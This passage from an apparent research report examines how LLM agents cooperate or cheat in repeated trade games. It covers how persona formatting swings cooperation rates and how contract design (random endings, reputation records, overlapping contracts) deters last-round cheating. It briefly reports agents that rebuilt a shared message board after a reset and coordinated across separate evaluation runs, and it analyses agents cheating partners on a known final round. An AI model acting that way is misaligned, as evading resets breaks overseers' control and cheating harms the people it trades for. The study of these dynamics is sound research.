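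The table gives the change in cooperation in percentage points. The last row gives the size, but not the direction, of the largest difference between any two of four ways of presenting the record. A dagger marks a change that could be due to chance.

| Change in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona as a bullet list instead of prose | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
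| Persona as a table instead of prose | −1.2† | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Moral wording instead of standard game terms | +19.3 | +0.8† | −9.0† | +2.2 |
| Wording about risk instead of standard game terms | +4.7† | +3.3 | −7.5† | −6.7 |
| Format of the record | 6.2 | 2.7† | 13.8† | 1.0† |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bullet list. The game, number of rounds and payoffs were identical, so backward induction predicts zero cooperation for both. The layout change, which most developers would consider harmless, shifted Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation by 36 points. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the same model's cooperation fell by only about 8 points when the chance of the match ending after each round rose from 10% to 25%. This comparison is rough because the opponents and prompts were different.

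The prose persona ends with "while staying competitive", whereas the list and table personas have a separate instruction to stay strategic and competitive. This difference could explain Gemini's results, which were almost the same for the list and the table, but it can't explain GPT-5.2's. Only the list reduced GPT-5.2's cooperation, even though the table contains nearly the same words.

Testing against scripted partners wouldn't have revealed this. In the group's first audit, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 agents also played against a script that always cooperates. Agents with the table persona earned 2.00 points a round more than those with the prose persona. Payoffs against this script range from 3 for constant cooperation to 5 for constant defection, so the prose agents must have cooperated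 in practically every round and the table agents in practically none. Yet in the later audit, two GPT-5.2 agents with the table persona cooperated with each other 97% of the time. An agent can't know its partner's habits before the first move, so some other difference between the two set-ups must have mattered. One candidate is the partner's label in the record, which is "opponent" for a script and "other agent" for another language model.

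A model may be unstable in one test and stable in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive of the four models to the bullet list. But when Pechon-Elkins and Chun described a bluffing game in three ways, Haiku bluffed on 58–59% of its weak hands each time, while GPT-4o mini's rate ranged from 8% to about two-thirds.

Ye and colleagues conclude that a claim based on simulated agents should be no stronger than the checks behind it. In a later audit, they sort claims into four categories: robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, and inconclusive. The claim "GPT-5.2 cooperates in a ten-round game" would be sensitive to implementation. So, probably, are many results on planning horizons that come from a single prompt, including some that agree with theory.

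Neither audit varied the horizon, and Ye and colleagues list this as a limitation. It is therefore unclear whether changing T or δ would still have a visible effect when the persona's format also varies. An experiment could test this by combining each of the three personas with two endings, a stated ten rounds and a stated 90% chance of continuing. If cooperation differed more between personas than between endings, a fixed-horizon model would capture only a minor influence on the outcome.

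### Horizons that change in deployment

Even a well-chosen prompt describes the horizon only as it was when the prompt was written. The simplest example is an agent that crashes after the seventh of ten Fridays and restarts from its original prompt. It may think it has ten Fridays left when it has three, and so plan to cheat on a last Friday that never comes, much like an agent with a rolling horizon.

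Ending a run doesn't always end the interaction. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes agents that rebuilt a shared message board after a reset and others that coordinated across separate evaluation runs.

Operators also extend budgets and contracts at short notice. Suppose an agent plans for ten Fridays, cheats on the tenth and has earned 32 when the firms agree to five more. A grim-trigger partner now sends rejects, and the agent finishes with 37. If it had stayed honest until the new last Friday and cheated then, it would have finished with 47. Cheating on the tenth Friday earned it 2 more that week but 12 less over the extension. Against such a partner, honesty on the tenth Friday is the better choice if the chance of the extension is more than one in six.

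Replacing a partner's model can change both its memory and its disposition. Occasional replacements hardly weaken deterrence. If the partner has a 2% chance each week of being replaced by a successor that knows nothing about the past, the effective continuation probability in the weekly swap falls from 0.98 to about 0.96, still far above 1/2. An announced replacement date weakens deterrence more. If both firms know that one agent's model will be replaced in November by one without the old record, the last Friday before the change works as a last round, even though trade continues the week after. Passing the record to the new model prevents this. The new model may still behave differently, as Cahyono's newcomers did when they rejected work that the remaining agent went on accepting.

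An agent's principal, the person or firm it acts for, usually outlasts the agent's task. An agent that considers only its ten Fridays gains €2,000 for its firm by cheating on the last one. But if cheating also carries a 5% chance of losing a customer worth €40,000, the expected gain is zero. The firm should therefore describe its own horizon in the prompt, for instance by saying that it expects to deal with this partner, and with others who know the partner, for years. Jung and colleagues' test of the reminder is the closest evidence that such a sentence can work. The persona audits are a reason to try several versions of it.

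### Designing the end of an interaction

A known last round causes much of the trouble, so a designer can try to remove it or make it matter less. The most direct method is a random ending. Instead of signing for ten Fridays, the firms could agree to a 10% chance of ending the arrangement after each swap. The expected length is still ten swaps, but δ is 0.9, which is high enough to deter cheating under either grim trigger or tit-for-tat. The agreement must not include a maximum number of weeks, because a known maximum restores backward induction in theory. The random draw should also be outside both firms' control, because a firm that can end the arrangement whenever it likes will know which Friday is the last before its partner does.

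Experimenters have tested random endings more than the other remedies, with mixed results. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, two reasoning models responded much as theory predicts, but the models tested by Zheng and colleagues barely reacted to the probability that the game would continue. A firm should therefore test the exact model and prompt wording it plans to use.

Hiding a fixed end from the agents is easier, and agents that couldn't see the end cooperated steadily in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's 400 games. But every game hid the length, so the results can't show whether hiding it made the difference. Hiding the end also works only if neither agent knows it. If firm A hides the date from its own agent but firm B's agent can read the contract, only B's agent can exploit the last round.

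The timing of a renewal decision also matters. If the firms decide after the tenth Friday, the agents remain uncertain throughout, and a 9% chance of renewal can sustain cooperation to the end. If the firms decide after the fifth not to renew, both agents know that only five Fridays remain, and backward induction applies to all five. Announcing only renewals early doesn't solve this, since the partner can infer from silence after the usual date that the contract won't continue.

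With a reputation record, cheating in the last round of one relationship can hurt a firm in its others. Suppose a firm also swaps parts with a second partner on the same terms, and that partner reads a shared record and retaliates permanently against known cheats. Cheating the first partner on the tenth Friday still gains the firm 2, but it now loses 2 on every Friday left with the second, so cheating is a losing move if two or more remain. The record has to be accurate, and more detail isn't always better, as the games of Tewolde and colleagues showed. A record also can't replace a market that stays open, since Zhu and colleagues found that gossip barely changed how reasoning models behaved when the whole game had a known end.

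The tests in *SODE* can show whether an agent cares about its record. The agent plays a single round with a stranger, and the prompt says either that future partners will see its choice and that the choice will change its public score, or that the choice is anonymous. The difference in cooperation shows how much the prospect of a record restrains the agent. A second test varies the stranger's score among high, medium and low to see whether the agent treats partners with good records better. An owner could run both tests on a purchasing agent before relying on a shared register of deliveries.

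Overlapping contracts have a similar effect with only two firms. If a second ten-Friday contract starts after the fifth Friday of the first, it still has five Fridays to run when the first one ends. An agent that cheats on the last Friday of the first contract gains 2 but loses 10 if its partner retaliates under the second. The relationship then has one last round instead of one per contract, which would help with an agent like Gemini 3 Pro that cheats only when the prompt announces the final round. As with an early renewal decision, the drawback is that both sides know the end is near once one of them declines to sign the next contract.

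The case for overlapping contracts rests on this arithmetic, since none of the experiments described so far include them. It also assumes that the agents connect the two contracts. If each firm runs them as separate sessions with separate memories, the agent handling the second contract never learns about the bad crate in the first, so the last Friday of every contract is again a last round.
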